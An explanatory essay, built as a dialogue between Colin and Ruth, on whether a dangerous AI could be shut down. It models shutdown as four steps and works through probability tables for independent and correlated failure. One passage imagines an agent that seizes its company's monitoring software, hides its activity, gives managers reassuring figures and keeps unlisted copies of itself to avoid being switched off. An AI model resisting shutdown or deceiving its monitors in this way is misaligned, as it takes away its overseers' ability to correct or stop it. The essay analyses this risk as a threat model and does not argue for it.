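In the usual exchange, Colin has seen a headline about AI killing everyone and says that surely somebody would just switch it off. Ruth replies that the AI would be far cleverer than he is and would have seen that coming. Colin says it's a computer and needs electricity. Ruth says that people who play against chess programs always think they have found a good move, too. Although neither has said anything false, Colin decides that Ruth got her ideas from films, and she decides that he hasn't thought about it.

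In the other version, Colin says he is assuming that the AI runs in buildings its company controls, that someone there will see trouble coming, that the boss would rather lose a week's sales than take the risk, and that nobody will turn it back on. Ruth says she would bet he is right about most of today's systems. She is worried about a later one, and she assumes that it has a long job it can't finish if it's off, that its makers haven't got it to care enough about being told to stop, and that it can already reach other computers. If any of those assumptions is false, she says, his switch will probably work.

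Colin asks why anyone would build such a thing. Ruth points out that companies already sell agents that do long jobs with internet access, so only her second assumption is in real doubt. She admits that she can't prove it, and that the newest models nearly always stop when they can check who is asking. Colin admits that he had been picturing one building. He says his plan doesn't work at all if the company has published the weights. For a model that stays on company servers, he still thinks each of his steps is close to certain. When Ruth asks how close, he says 99 per cent, and she says 90.

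### Ninety or ninety-nine

Both numbers sound like "very likely", but a shutdown has to succeed at four steps, from noticing the danger to keeping the system off. The table shows what follows if the steps are independent, meaning that trouble with one does not make trouble with the others more likely.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all four work | Chance of success in all of five emergencies |
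|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

Ruth's figure means that one shutdown in three goes wrong, and Colin's means that one in 25 does. They could make some progress by looking at records of how long companies take to notice an intruding agent and how often they find a copy that wasn't on the list.

This calculation doesn't hold if the AI resists, because one act of interference can spoil several steps. An agent that gained control of its company's monitoring software could hide its activity from the staff who watch it, give managers reassuring figures when they meet to decide whether to shut it down, and keep three copies of itself off the list the engineers work from.

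Suppose that a shutdown takes four steps and that one system in ten resists. Each step works 99 per cent of the time on the other nine systems and half the time on the one that resists, which averages about 94 per cent (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5). Someone who knew only that average and treated the steps as independent would expect a shutdown to succeed 78 per cent of the time. The true figure is 87 per cent, because the failures are concentrated in the same few cases.

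Bunching makes a second attempt much less likely to succeed. Against a resisting system, all four steps work only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Once a first attempt has failed, the chance that the system is a resisting one rises from 10 per cent to 73 per cent, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 31 per cent, compared with 78 per cent on the independent calculation. So the hope that people who miss a warning on Monday may catch it on Tuesday is sound for ordinary faults but much weaker for resistance.

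A badly run company can also make the failures happen together. OpenAI had two lapses in July, one over the agents' message board and one over the forgotten checkpoint, and neither required an AI that wanted to stay on.

Colin should concede that his 99 per cent comes from systems that didn't resist, and that it tells him little about one that does. He should also drop the word "always", which appears in Field's statement, because no list of four steps can support it. Ruth might have to concede more than she expects. Her case depends on the share of systems that resist, which is determined by training and not by how clever the AI is, and developers can change the training and test the result. If the share were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, shutdowns would succeed 96 per cent of the time, just as Colin said, and resistance would defeat only about one in 1,000 of them. She would then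 have to argue from how bad that one failure could be.
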